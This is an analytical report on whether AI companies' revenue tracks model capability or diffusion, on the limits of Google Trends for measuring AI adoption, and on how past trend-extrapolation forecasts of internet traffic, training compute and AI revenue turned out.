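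Many firms are also turning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each token. Enterprise Technology Research surveyed 200 companies in September 2026 and found that such models handled more than a third of their tokens, up from 23% a year earlier. The companies expected the share to reach 41% within another year. On the software firm Vercel's gateway, which connects developers with AI models, the share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The telecoms company AT&T, which processes 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims for 70% within a year, according to the same report.

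In the survey, the sellers of closed models had a modest direct loss. If their share of tokens fell from 77% to 66%, they lost about one seventh of the volume they would otherwise have had, in a year when revenue multiplied several times over. Vercel's figures imply a loss of more than half, but developers who use a gateway can change models more easily than most companies. The indirect effect may be larger, because cheap alternatives force the closed labs to cut prices for the customers they keep.

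Finally, firms have started to limit what they spend. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reports that billing by use has raised some customers' costs from a flat $200 a month to several thousand dollars, and that more of them are cutting back. Big Technology (2026) quotes Christian Klein, chief executive of the software company SAP, saying his firm doesn't always need the best model. When models improve, a firm with a fixed budget gets more for its money but spends the same amount, so revenue from that firm does not rise.

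### The third quarter of 2026 as a test

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If revenue closely followed capability within a few months, revenue growth should have risen. This is good evidence against a close short-term link at Anthropic, but weaker evidence against a link over several years.

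Much of the measured acceleration came from unreleased models, which could not have earned revenue from customers in the third quarter, and progress in the public models was slower. This is one reason for caution about attributing revenue growth to capability.

Buyers also need time to respond to available models. In the diffusion equation, suppose that r is 4 per year and that improving models enlarge the market at a rate of 2 per year. If faster progress raises that rate to 3, revenue growth rises from 2.0 to only 2.4 after three months and 2.8 after a year. Nobody has measured the real delay, and it probably differs between products. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% within part of a quarter after it launched GPT-5.6 in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison quotes. That response took weeks, but it may have come largely from customers who switched from other labs.

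A delay can hide an acceleration but can't turn it into a slowdown, so something else must have reduced Anthropic's growth. Under the threshold account, one possible cause is that the market for coding agents was filling up before the next threshold was reached. OpenAI's recovery suggests that competition also played a part. thezvi adds that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and that its data retention terms for Fable put some off.

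Grandhi reports that Anthropic also cut off customers in August who had broken its terms. They had supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September. Because they paid nothing in September, they must have made up about 7% of revenue before then. If so, about $60 billion of the $65 billion run rate at the end of July came from other customers. Growth from $60 billion to $71 billion by the end of September was about 8% a month, compared with 4% if measured from the full $65 billion. The lost customers therefore explain less than half of the fall in growth from the 14% a month of early summer.

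The combined revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is unaffected by customers switching between the two, also slowed in the third quarter. That figure leaves out open-weight models and the in-house systems of large firms. The slowdown also does not mean that customers found the models less useful. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculated that the time horizon still doubled about every three months when it counted only tasks that AI completed within a set fraction of the human cost. It cautions that the models may have succeeded mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length. If the result holds, customers were getting more work for their money while their total spending grew more slowly.

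### The AI Futures Project's revenue model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses revenue to help predict when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The group first used METR's time horizon but found it hard to say what horizon an Automated Coder would have. It now also uses revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

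In the revenue version, the leading developer's annualized revenue R depends on its score E on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

Here R₀ and E₀ are the present revenue and score. Revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the index, a ratio the group found in past data. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue would grow tenfold a year at that pace. The group then guesses how much an AI company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and finds when the curve reaches that revenue. Because revenue depends on capability instead of the date, the forecast changes if data centre construction slows or if AI speeds up AI research.

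The group acknowledges that the formula leaves out the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers and the profit margin on that service. It adds that even with both held constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of the index. To allow for this, the forecasters assume current growth of 5- to 7-fold a year instead of the tenfold growth in Anthropic's record. They give uplift the most weight because they find it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

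The historical fit is weak evidence that capability drives revenue, because any series that grows tenfold a year will fit this formula against any index that rises 15 points a year, even if diffusion caused all the growth. A better test is whether the two speed up and slow down together, and in 2026 they did not. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which under the formula implies capability gains of 5.8 points and then 2.5. Progress on Anthropic's internal index did not slow by anything close to half.

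Forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if people who had not seen the other forecasts had chosen the inputs. The forecasters chose them by judgment and tried not to look at the results first, but they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

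### Data that would separate progress from diffusion

Spending by existing customers is a useful starting point because its growth doesn't come from the product spreading to new buyers. Anthropic publishes a related figure, net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent before. It was about 900% at the end of September 2026, while revenue over the past 12 months was about 13 times that of the 12 months before. If the 900% covers all customers over the same periods, customers from a year earlier now account for roughly 9/13, or 70%, of revenue, and new customers account for the other 30%. OnlyCFO warns that such an average can be far from the typical customer's experience, and Anthropic's few largest customers weigh heavily in it.

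That 70% still mixes progress with diffusion, because products also spread inside companies. A bank that gives Claude to 50 programmers one year and 5,000 the next may spend a hundred times as much on the same model. As a sign of this spread, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that among customers spending at least $100,000 a year, the share using both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications rose from about 30% at the end of 2025 to more than half in the third quarter. To separate progress from diffusion, Anthropic would have to publish spending per active user, at constant prices, for people who started at least a year ago. A rise in that figure after a new model came out would point to progress. Growth in the number of users would point mainly to diffusion, though some people join only because the models have improved.

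Usage-based sales are a better place than subscriptions to look for an effect of capability. About 40 million smaller customers supplied 26% of Anthropic's revenue over the past 12 months, according to the research firm Sacra, or about $230 each. Many probably pay a flat fee, so this part of revenue grows mainly when more people subscribe or move to a more expensive plan. Usage-based sales, which are billed by the token, can also grow when existing customers give the models longer tasks.

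Events that change which models people can use would be stronger evidence than trends. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 for people who were not US citizens, The Decoder reports. If Anthropic published monthly sales by country, analysts could compare spending inside and outside the United States before and after the order. A drop abroad would show how much revenue depends on access to the strongest model, unless the order also made foreign customers distrust Anthropic's other products.

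## What search interest can and cannot show about AI adoption

Revenue figures leave out people who use AI without paying for it. Google Trends might fill that gap because it is free, up to date and available for most countries. Charts of searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" rise steeply from late 2022. Whether the rise shows exponential growth in AI use depends on how Google builds the index and on why people search for a product's name.

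### How Google builds the index

Google describes the method in its help pages. It works from a sample, because processing all of the billions of searches made each day would take too long, and it drops repeated searches by the same person over a short period. For each day, week or month, it divides the searches for a query by all searches in the same place and period. It then scales the results so that the highest becomes 100. If q is the number of searches for the query and Q the number of all searches, then

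index = 100 × (q/Q) / (highest q/Q in the chart)

The growth rate of the index is therefore the growth rate of searches for the term (q) minus the growth rate of all Google searches (Q). If searches for "ChatGPT" stay level while all Google searches fall by 10%, the index for "ChatGPT" rises by 11%. Nobody outside Google knows exactly how Q is changing as people take questions to chatbots. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, but also that some research finds fewer searches. *Five Percent*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, finds no decline.

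In *ChatGPT Gets Googled More Than YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, and TikTok* (2026), the marketing company Ahrefs estimates that there were about 460 million searches for ChatGPT in August 2025, less than 1% of all Google searches. That share can't exceed 100%, but its practical limit is probably much lower. Searches for Google's own name, which led Ahrefs' comparison, came to 1.1 billion a month in early 2022. ChatGPT would pass that figure after little more than one further doubling.

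A new peak also rescales all earlier scores. A month that scored 100 as the peak drops to 25 once a later month has four times its search share. The same month can therefore have different scores in downloads that cover different periods.

### What rounding does to a growing series

Google reports search interest in whole numbers, and this rounding distorts the early part of a fast-growing series most. If a query's share of searches doubles every quarter for two years, its true continuous growth rate is 2.77 per year throughout.

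| Quarter | True value | Reported value | Growth rate per year from reported values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1 | undefined |
| 3 | 1.56 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 3 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 6 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 13 | 3.09 |
| 7 | 25 | 25 | 2.62 |
| 8 | 50 | 50 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 2.77 |

In the reported values, growth appears to slow sharply in the fourth quarter and then recover, although the underlying growth rate did not change. The third-quarter rate is correct only by luck. A reported 1 can stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and a reported 2 for anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so a rise from 1 to 2 could reflect anything from no growth to a fivefold increase.

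Rounding can shift a value by up to half a point, which is 5% at a value of 10. A series doubles only 3.3 times between 10 and 100, so one download contains about three doublings that are precise enough to measure. A news event can leave even fewer. Suppose a search term's share doubles every quarter for nine quarters, then quadruples in the tenth. With the tenth quarter set to 100, the earlier values become 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 13 and 25.

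Google reports search interest as 0 when a query has too few searches to pass a privacy threshold, and shows the smallest positive values as "<1" (Moon and Barlev, 2026, *Google search data for psychological scientists*). A 0 is therefore a missing value, and treating it as a measured zero makes later growth look larger than it was.

Analysts can recover the early growth by downloading it separately. A chart of only the first five quarters in the table would show 6, 13, 25, 50 and 100. Moon and Barlev join downloads that overlap in time by multiplying one by the ratio between them in the shared period. In July 2025, Google announced a test version of a service that keeps the same scale across requests but still gives no absolute numbers (Google, 2025).

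### Search terms and topics

Google Trends can chart a word as a search term or as a topic, and the two results can differ a lot. Google's *Compare Trends search terms* explains that a search term matches every search that contains the word, so "banana" includes "banana sandwich", but it does not match misspellings, plurals or synonyms. The term "chatgpt" includes searches for "chatgpt login" but misses searches for "chat gpt". A topic groups searches for one concept in all languages.

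Google News Initiative, Google's training programme for journalists, calls topics generally more reliable and advises comparing them only with other topics. Moon and Barlev are more cautious, because Google does not publish what a topic contains. They found that the worldwide topic for weather apparently left out the Spanish words for it. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) report in *Where there's a will there's a way* that the topic for ChatGPT as software has no data before 18 June 2023. It therefore misses the product's first six months, when its user numbers grew fastest.

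Other AI names are more ambiguous. "Gemini" is also a star sign and "Claude" a first name, so the plain search terms include searches unrelated to AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in *Google Trends Data* that it had to remove the drawing program Adobe Illustrator from the topics related to "AI".

### How much the index changes between downloads

Google draws a new sample every day, so the same request returns different numbers on different days. If the sample contains k searches for the query, the random error is roughly 1/√k of the value, or 10% for 100 searches and 1% for 10,000. The error is largest for rare queries and small countries.

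Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded the series for "GDP Growth" in Brazil several times. Two of the downloads had a correlation of only 0.496, but the averages of two separate sets of seven downloads had a correlation of 0.92. Cebrián and Domenech (2023), in *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, requested data on searches for four Austrian cities on six days and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.94 with the first day's data. For two of the cities, forecasts of tourist arrivals based on different downloads differed by more than 5% of average monthly arrivals.

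Many zeros in a search series are a good warning sign of sampling error. Moon and Barlev compared downloads from six days, using a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1. Agreement averaged 0.95 for series without zeros, 0.73 for series with up to 10% zeros and 0.06 for series with more than half zeros. Worldwide searches for "ChatGPT" are common enough that sampling error should hardly matter, but it could matter a great deal for a small AI product or for daily data from a small country.

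Changes to Google's data collection are harder to deal with, because averaging does not remove them. Google Trends marks such changes at the start of 2011, 2016, 2017 and 2022. Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, measured the 2022 change in a related service for health researchers by comparing data on 421 topics in 30 countries, downloaded five weeks before Google introduced the change, with a later download. The median correlation between the old and new downloads was about 0.96 for 2019 to 2021. For the first months of 2022 it was 0.26, and the new values were generally higher.

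ChatGPT appeared eleven months after that break, so its series is unaffected. But a chart of "AI" that starts in 2021 crosses the break, and part of its rise during 2022 may come from the new sample. The data shifted again after ChatGPT's launch. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) found 40% more zeros in its flu-related data from the start of 2024, probably because Google had changed its method again.

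### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. It produced estimates sooner than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, but the CDC's counts showed that they were off. Google's engineers chose about 45 search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 CDC data points. With so many candidates, some matched only because they also peaked in winter, such as searches about high school basketball, which the engineers removed by hand. The system then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

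Google revised the model that year, but its estimates then erred in the other direction and were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figure in early 2013. A simple projection from the CDC's older reports had an average error about a third smaller.

Moon and Barlev blame part of the failure on people who were not ill but searched for flu because it was in the news, but news coverage cannot easily explain an error that lasted two years. Google also changed its search engine during that time. It began to suggest related searches in 2011 and to offer possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever in 2012, and both changes could have increased searches about flu even if no more people had it.

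A model that combined Google's flu estimates with the CDC's older reports was still more accurate than either alone. Djorno and colleagues found that raw Google Trends data made their forecasts of flu hospitalisations worse than using no search data, while data they had first grouped, smoothed and corrected for long-term trends improved accuracy by 58% nationally. In both cases, researchers could correct the search data against a regular official count, which does not exist for AI use.

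### Searches for AI since late 2022

In one of the first comparisons, *How popular is ChatGPT?* (2023), Harlan Stewart of the research group AI Impacts found that Americans had searched for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift or the rapper Drake since its launch on 30 November 2022. They had searched for the word game Wordle about three times as often as for ChatGPT, although searches for Wordle had fallen by two thirds since the previous spring. Worldwide searches about AI had roughly tripled in under a year, from about as many as for dinosaurs to about as many as for birds.

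American searches for OpenAI had also risen about 15-fold in less than three months. At that pace they would have risen more than 100,000-fold in a year. That figure is absurd because one event caused the jump, so a growth rate calculated over such a short period doesn't describe a continuing trend.

A second post, AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*, counted users instead of searches and found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had spread faster than ChatGPT.

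ChatGPT's growth paused in the summer of 2023, but user numbers later multiplied several times over, so the pause was not the top of an S-curve. Web traffic fell by 9.7% in June, its first decline, according to Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT's explosive growth shows first decline in traffic since launch* (2023). Some observers thought the boom was over. In an article that also drew on search trends, Fortune (2023) quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that adoption was "now stagnating" and arguing that a real boom would not pause for the school holidays.

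Bao and colleagues report that ChatGPT accounted for over 90% of Google searches for major language models between June 2023 and June 2024.

Nobody appears to have published a careful analysis of the index for 2025 and 2026, with repeated downloads and a comparison of growth curves. The available readings are mostly rankings from single charts:

- Ahrefs estimates that ChatGPT passed TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube in monthly searches between September 2024 and April 2025.
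- Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude*, an Italian article from 2026, found ChatGPT ahead of its rivals over the previous year. Searches for Google's Gemini had a huge worldwide peak around September 2025, which the article links to a new image tool.
- Canback (2026), in *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States*, a personal web page from March, found that only YouTube and American football exceeded AI.
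- Infostart's *Megjelent a ranglista* (2026), a Hungarian report from May, put searches for ChatGPT at 1.6 times those for Gemini worldwide and about three times in Hungary. In the United States, Claude had almost caught up with Gemini.

These readings support the claim that searches for AI products rose a great deal and spread from one product to several. They cannot show whether the rise was exponential, because a ranking or a single total fits any shape of growth. Searches for "ChatGPT" have also become a poorer measure of interest in AI as a whole, since a slowdown in them could reflect the success of Gemini and Claude.

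### Searches compared with user numbers

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its launch, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. It had 200 million weekly users in August 2024, according to the OpenAI figure reported in PC Gamer's *In just two years, ChatGPT users have doubled to 200 million*, and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Graphite. Weekly users therefore quadrupled in 14 months, doubling about every seven months. Searches also rose strongly over that period.

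ChatGPT has fewer searches than users. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites a study made with OpenAI in which weekly users passed 750 million during 2025. If that many people used ChatGPT in a week, and people searched for it 460 million times in all of August, then at least 290 million users did not search for it that month. The true number must be higher, because some people searched more than once. Searches are also a poor guide to which service has more users, since YouTube has many more users than ChatGPT but fewer searches.

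The gap also differs between products. Fortune (2026) gives an estimated 810 million monthly users for ChatGPT in late 2025 and more than 650 million for Gemini, a ratio below 1.25. A few months later, ChatGPT had 1.6 times as many searches as Gemini. Gemini is built into Google's own products, so fewer of its users need to search for it.

User counts have problems too. Fortune's figure of 810 million monthly users is barely above Graphite's 800 million weekly users, although a monthly count should be much larger because it also includes people who use the product less than weekly. In June 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported over a billion monthly users. Combining that figure with the weekly ones would give a false growth rate.

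### Why searching and using come apart

Many people search for a product mainly when they first want to try it. If only new users search, the number of searches follows the number of new users, not total users. Under exponential growth, both numbers grow at the same rate, but on an S-curve they don't. If N is the number of users, K the ceiling and r the early growth rate, then users grow at the rate r(1 − N/K), while searches grow at r(1 − 2N/K). Searches therefore peak when users reach half their ceiling, then fall while the product is still spreading.

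| Users, % of ceiling | Index if only new users search | Index if all users search equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 11 |
| 30 | 84 | 33 |
| 50 | 100 | 56 |
| 70 | 84 | 78 |
| 90 | 36 | 100 |

Search interest can miss growth in AI use because the share of users who search for a product can change. Some people type "chatgpt" into Google every time they want to open the website, while others use an app and never search for it. Graphite estimates that 83% of AI use worldwide takes place in mobile apps. If users doubled from 400 million to 800 million in a year while the share who reach the product through Google fell from 40% to 20%, the number of people searching would stay at 160 million and the index would show no growth.

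Search interest captures even less of the AI use inside other products. Battelle (2026) writes in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* that more than a billion people use AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, and that its queries are doubling every quarter by Google's estimate. Someone who asks AI Mode about a holiday in Rome adds to searches about Rome, not searches for "AI". Questions typed into ChatGPT don't appear in Google Trends. Velasco (2026) reports OpenAI's claims about how many searches now happen there in *ChatGPT Comes For Google's Lunch Money With 20% Search Volume Claim*.

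News inflates the index relative to use, because people look up products they have read about but may never use. In an extreme example from Moon and Barlev, British searches on the topic of boredom rose sharply on 5 June 2023 because "ennui" was that day's Wordle answer. Gemini's September 2025 peak is harder to interpret, because a popular image tool attracts both curious readers and real users.

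Automated searches could also inflate the index. Assertive Media, a marketing company, noticed that worldwide interest in "seo" (search engine optimisation) rose almost vertically to a record in 2025 and 2026, after two decades of slow change. It suspects the cause is AI Mode, which splits a question into many smaller searches. That explanation is probably wrong, because Google says it filters out internal searches by AI Mode and AI Overviews. But Google also says it may leave other automated searches in the data so that spammers do not learn it has detected them. Programs that check search rankings and AI agents that browse the web could therefore raise some series. No published evidence shows how much, and the effect is probably larger for "seo" than for a phrase such as "chatgpt login".

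### Questions the index can answer

The best argument for search interest is that it covers almost every country using one method, for free and with little delay. Google handles more than 90% of the world's internet searches. AI companies publish user numbers when it suits them, but they do not control search data, with the exception of Google, which competes with the others. Search interest can also track what people feel or do. Moon and Barlev cite a study in which British searches about boredom had a correlation of 0.85 with the boredom people reported in surveys.

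The index is well suited to dating changes in public attention. It shows that interest in AI jumped within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, which an annual survey could not have shown. It can also show whether attention lasted after a launch and which of several products people in a country search for most.

Search interest can also show seasonal patterns. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) examined searches for ChatGPT within Google's science category in India, Brazil, Argentina, the United States and Britain. Interest fell in December and January and again in the middle of the year, then recovered when classes resumed. This suggests that students account for much of the interest in that category. The pattern also supports a seasonal explanation for the 2023 dip over Chollet's reading.

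Google scales each separate chart to its own peak, so scores of 80 in one country's chart and 40 in another's don't show which country has more interest. To compare countries, analysts must put them in the same request, and even then they are comparing shares of searches, not numbers of people. According to Myburgh, Google handled under 4% of searches in China in 2022, so the index provides almost no information about one of the largest AI markets.

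Analysts can use the index to test whether search interest itself is growing exponentially, if they average several downloads, join overlapping periods and then apply the test procedure described earlier for short series. Google's new service would make this easier. Its data go back 1,800 days, so in December 2026 they start in the last days of 2021, just before the break in Google's data collection. The window moves forward every day, and from November 2027 it will no longer include the launch of ChatGPT.

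## How forecasts made by extending short trends have turned out

When a series is too short to show which curve it follows, many people forecast it by extending its recent growth. Some of these forecasts have been too high and others too low. The best-known cases are not a fair sample, because people write about large misses more often than about forecasts that were roughly right.

### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

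In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.6-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko traced the figure to UUNET, then one of the largest carriers of internet traffic, in a message quoted on a network operators' mailing list (Mauch, 2010).

The figure had been roughly right for two years. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimated traffic on the main US long-distance links. The growth factors below use the midpoint of each range.

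| December | Terabytes per month | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.3 | – |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0-fold |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6-fold |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2.2-fold |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.0-fold |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.0-fold |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1-fold |

Internet traffic doubled about every 112 days in 1995 and 1996, but by 1997 it was doubling once a year again. The Commerce Department therefore published its figure of a doubling every 100 days after the spurt had ended. Extending that rate from December 1997 gives 5 to 8 million terabytes a month for December 2000, which is 140 to 400 times the actual traffic.

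Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, each of about 150 million American users would have been receiving 5 megabits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that most users had modems that carried at most 0.028 megabits a second. He and Coffman write that there was always plenty of evidence of slower growth, but that few people were interested in looking for it.

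Evidence that seemed to support such forecasts was also easy to find. In 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that afternoon use had quickly reached over 80 of the 90 megabits a second available. But JANET's daily records show that traffic had risen by less than a third.

The belief affected investment. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3 Communications, cited the supposed doubling to financial analysts as proof that optical fibre supply could not keep up with demand. Coffman and Odlyzko write that the telecoms crash of that year came when investors realised that capacity greatly exceeded traffic.

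### Training compute after 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years because companies could afford many more chips, though it warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. Carey replied two months later in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that the largest experiments would soon become unaffordable at that pace.

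Growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI models slowed around 2018. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that it has grown 4.2-fold a year since then, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. OpenAI's earlier trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, is 11.5-fold a year. If that trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the game-playing system at the top of OpenAI's chart in late 2017, GPT-4 would have used several thousand times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates it did.

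OpenAI had measured the past trend correctly, as later estimates for the same years, using about twice as many AI systems, give a doubling time of 3.7 months. Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that researchers before 2018 used only a small part of the computing power available to them. Their use could grow very fast until they reached that limit, after which further growth required large dedicated clusters and better chips. AlphaGo Zero also made the trend look steeper, because it used far more computing power than other systems of its time, most of it on simulated games.

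Forecasts based on longer trends have done better. Epoch AI's 2022 analysis found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Its update, which covers models up to May 2024, found almost the same rate and recommended assuming four- to fivefold annual growth for the near future. Starting from Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, that growth gives 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations for July 2025. Grok 4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶.

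That success still depended on choosing the right data. Using only models released before June 2020, Epoch AI found that notable models as a whole had grown 3.2-fold a year and the largest ones 6.9-fold. Over five years, those rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of 47.

### Forecasts that were too low

METR's time horizon forecast, by contrast, was too low. Its March 2025 trend line, based on six years of data, projected 3.6 hours for March 2026. That month, METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, more than four times as long.

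METR had also seen tentative signs that the time horizon had been doubling every three to five months since 2024. At that pace, it would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to between 6 and 20 hours over the following 13 months. The short recent trend predicted better than the long one in this case, whereas for internet traffic the long trend would have been right. In both cases the forecaster had to judge whether a recent burst of growth would last, and could not tell from the length of the series.

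Anthropic's revenue forecast was also much too low, although it did not extend a trend. Late in 2025 the company expected revenue to roughly triple in 2026, to more than $15 billion, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble* (2026). Revenue had grown 11.9-fold in 2025, so the company was expecting growth to slow sharply. Instead, revenue reached $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the full-year forecast, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

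Simply extending the trend would have been closer. Another 11.9-fold rise would bring Anthropic's 2026 revenue to about $55 billion, and the company would need $21 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that. Extending the trend would also have been closer for its run rate. In October 2025 the company had a base case of $20 billion and a target of $26 billion for 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025). The run rate grew ninefold in 2025, and another ninefold rise would have taken it to $81 billion by the end of 2026. It reached that figure in October 2026.

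Companies have reason to forecast cautiously when an overestimate would leave them paying for data centres they cannot fill. Assuming a slowdown was also much more accurate for OpenAI. An internal document from the same autumn projected that revenue would grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $30 billion in 2026. By October 2026 OpenAI expected about $35 billion, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg.

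People can also extend a slowdown too far. After Anthropic's growth fell in the third quarter of 2026, investors cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). That figure must be the run rate, since revenue for the whole year will be far lower. The run rate passed $74 billion before the end of October.

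### When Anthropic would overtake OpenAI

In February 2026 Epoch AI projected when Anthropic's revenue run rate would pass OpenAI's. It fitted an exponential to each company's run rate from the time it first reached $1 billion. Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year (90% interval 8 to 12) and OpenAI's 3.4-fold (3.3 to 3.6). The fitted lines crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

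If R_A and R_O are the two run rates today and g_A and g_O their growth rates, the time until they are equal is

t = ln(R_O / R_A) / (g_A − g_O)

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue run rate was $9 billion and OpenAI's was $20 billion. If Anthropic's grows tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI after 0.74 years, in late September 2026, slightly later than Epoch AI's fit to the whole series predicts. If Anthropic's grows only sevenfold a year, it would do so more than four months later, in February 2027.

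Epoch AI itself gave reasons to doubt its forecast. It found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would move the date when its revenue overtakes OpenAI's to December 2026. It also noted that both companies expected slower growth than its trends implied, and that its intervals covered only statistical noise in the data. In the newsletter version, Epoch AI called extending recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues".

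Anthropic appeared to overtake OpenAI in April, when it announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) reported that it had passed OpenAI, whose run rate was about $25 billion. However, Anthropic's figure included its cloud partners' share of revenue and OpenAI's did not. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, cites a person familiar with the numbers who said that OpenAI's run rate would be up to $8 billion higher under Anthropic's method. That would have put OpenAI at as much as $33 billion, still ahead of Anthropic.

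OpenAI and Anthropic use different methods, but both follow US accounting rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Anthropic considers itself the main provider when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, whereas OpenAI considers Microsoft the main provider when a customer buys its models through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic in an internal memo of inflating its figures. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* casts doubt on her claim that OpenAI's own figures are close to what a listed company would have to report.

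Quarterly revenue is better evidence than run rates of when Anthropic passed OpenAI. OpenAI was still ahead in the first quarter. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved ahead in the second quarter, with $11.56 billion against OpenAI's $6.7 billion. An $8 billion adjustment to a $25 billion run rate is 32%, and adding 32% to OpenAI's second-quarter revenue brings it to only $8.8 billion. Anthropic therefore passed OpenAI between April and June with or without the adjustment, two to four months before Epoch AI's central date and well inside its interval.

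The projection was nearly right about the date but wrong about both growth rates. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first months of 2026, much faster than the trend, and OpenAI's rose only from $20 billion to $25 billion. The projection's 14-month interval also made the date easier to get right.

### How errors grow with the horizon

A forecaster who extends a trend can estimate the likely error from past forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies whose costs had fallen over time, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and household goods. For each year in the data, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the data up to that year. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

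Their method works on the logarithm of the cost, y. It measures the average yearly change μ over the last m years and extends it τ years from the latest value:

forecast of y after τ years = y today + μ × τ

If K is the typical size of the random part of a year's change, the average squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ in the last bracket represents random shocks, which accumulate because an unexpected drop in cost this year lowers the starting point for next year. The τ²/m term comes from errors in the estimated trend. A slightly wrong slope adds little error after one year but a lot after ten, and more years of data make the estimated slope more accurate. The remaining factor corrects for estimating K from the same few years. The table gives the typical error, the square root of this formula, in multiples of K.

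| Years ahead | 5 years of history | 16 years of history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

For solar panels, K is about 0.15. A five-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 2 when it is based on five years of history, and about 1.5 when it is based on 16 years.

Forecast errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to good years tending to follow good years, and they add a correction for it. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. Forecasts improved steadily as the history grew longer, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail.

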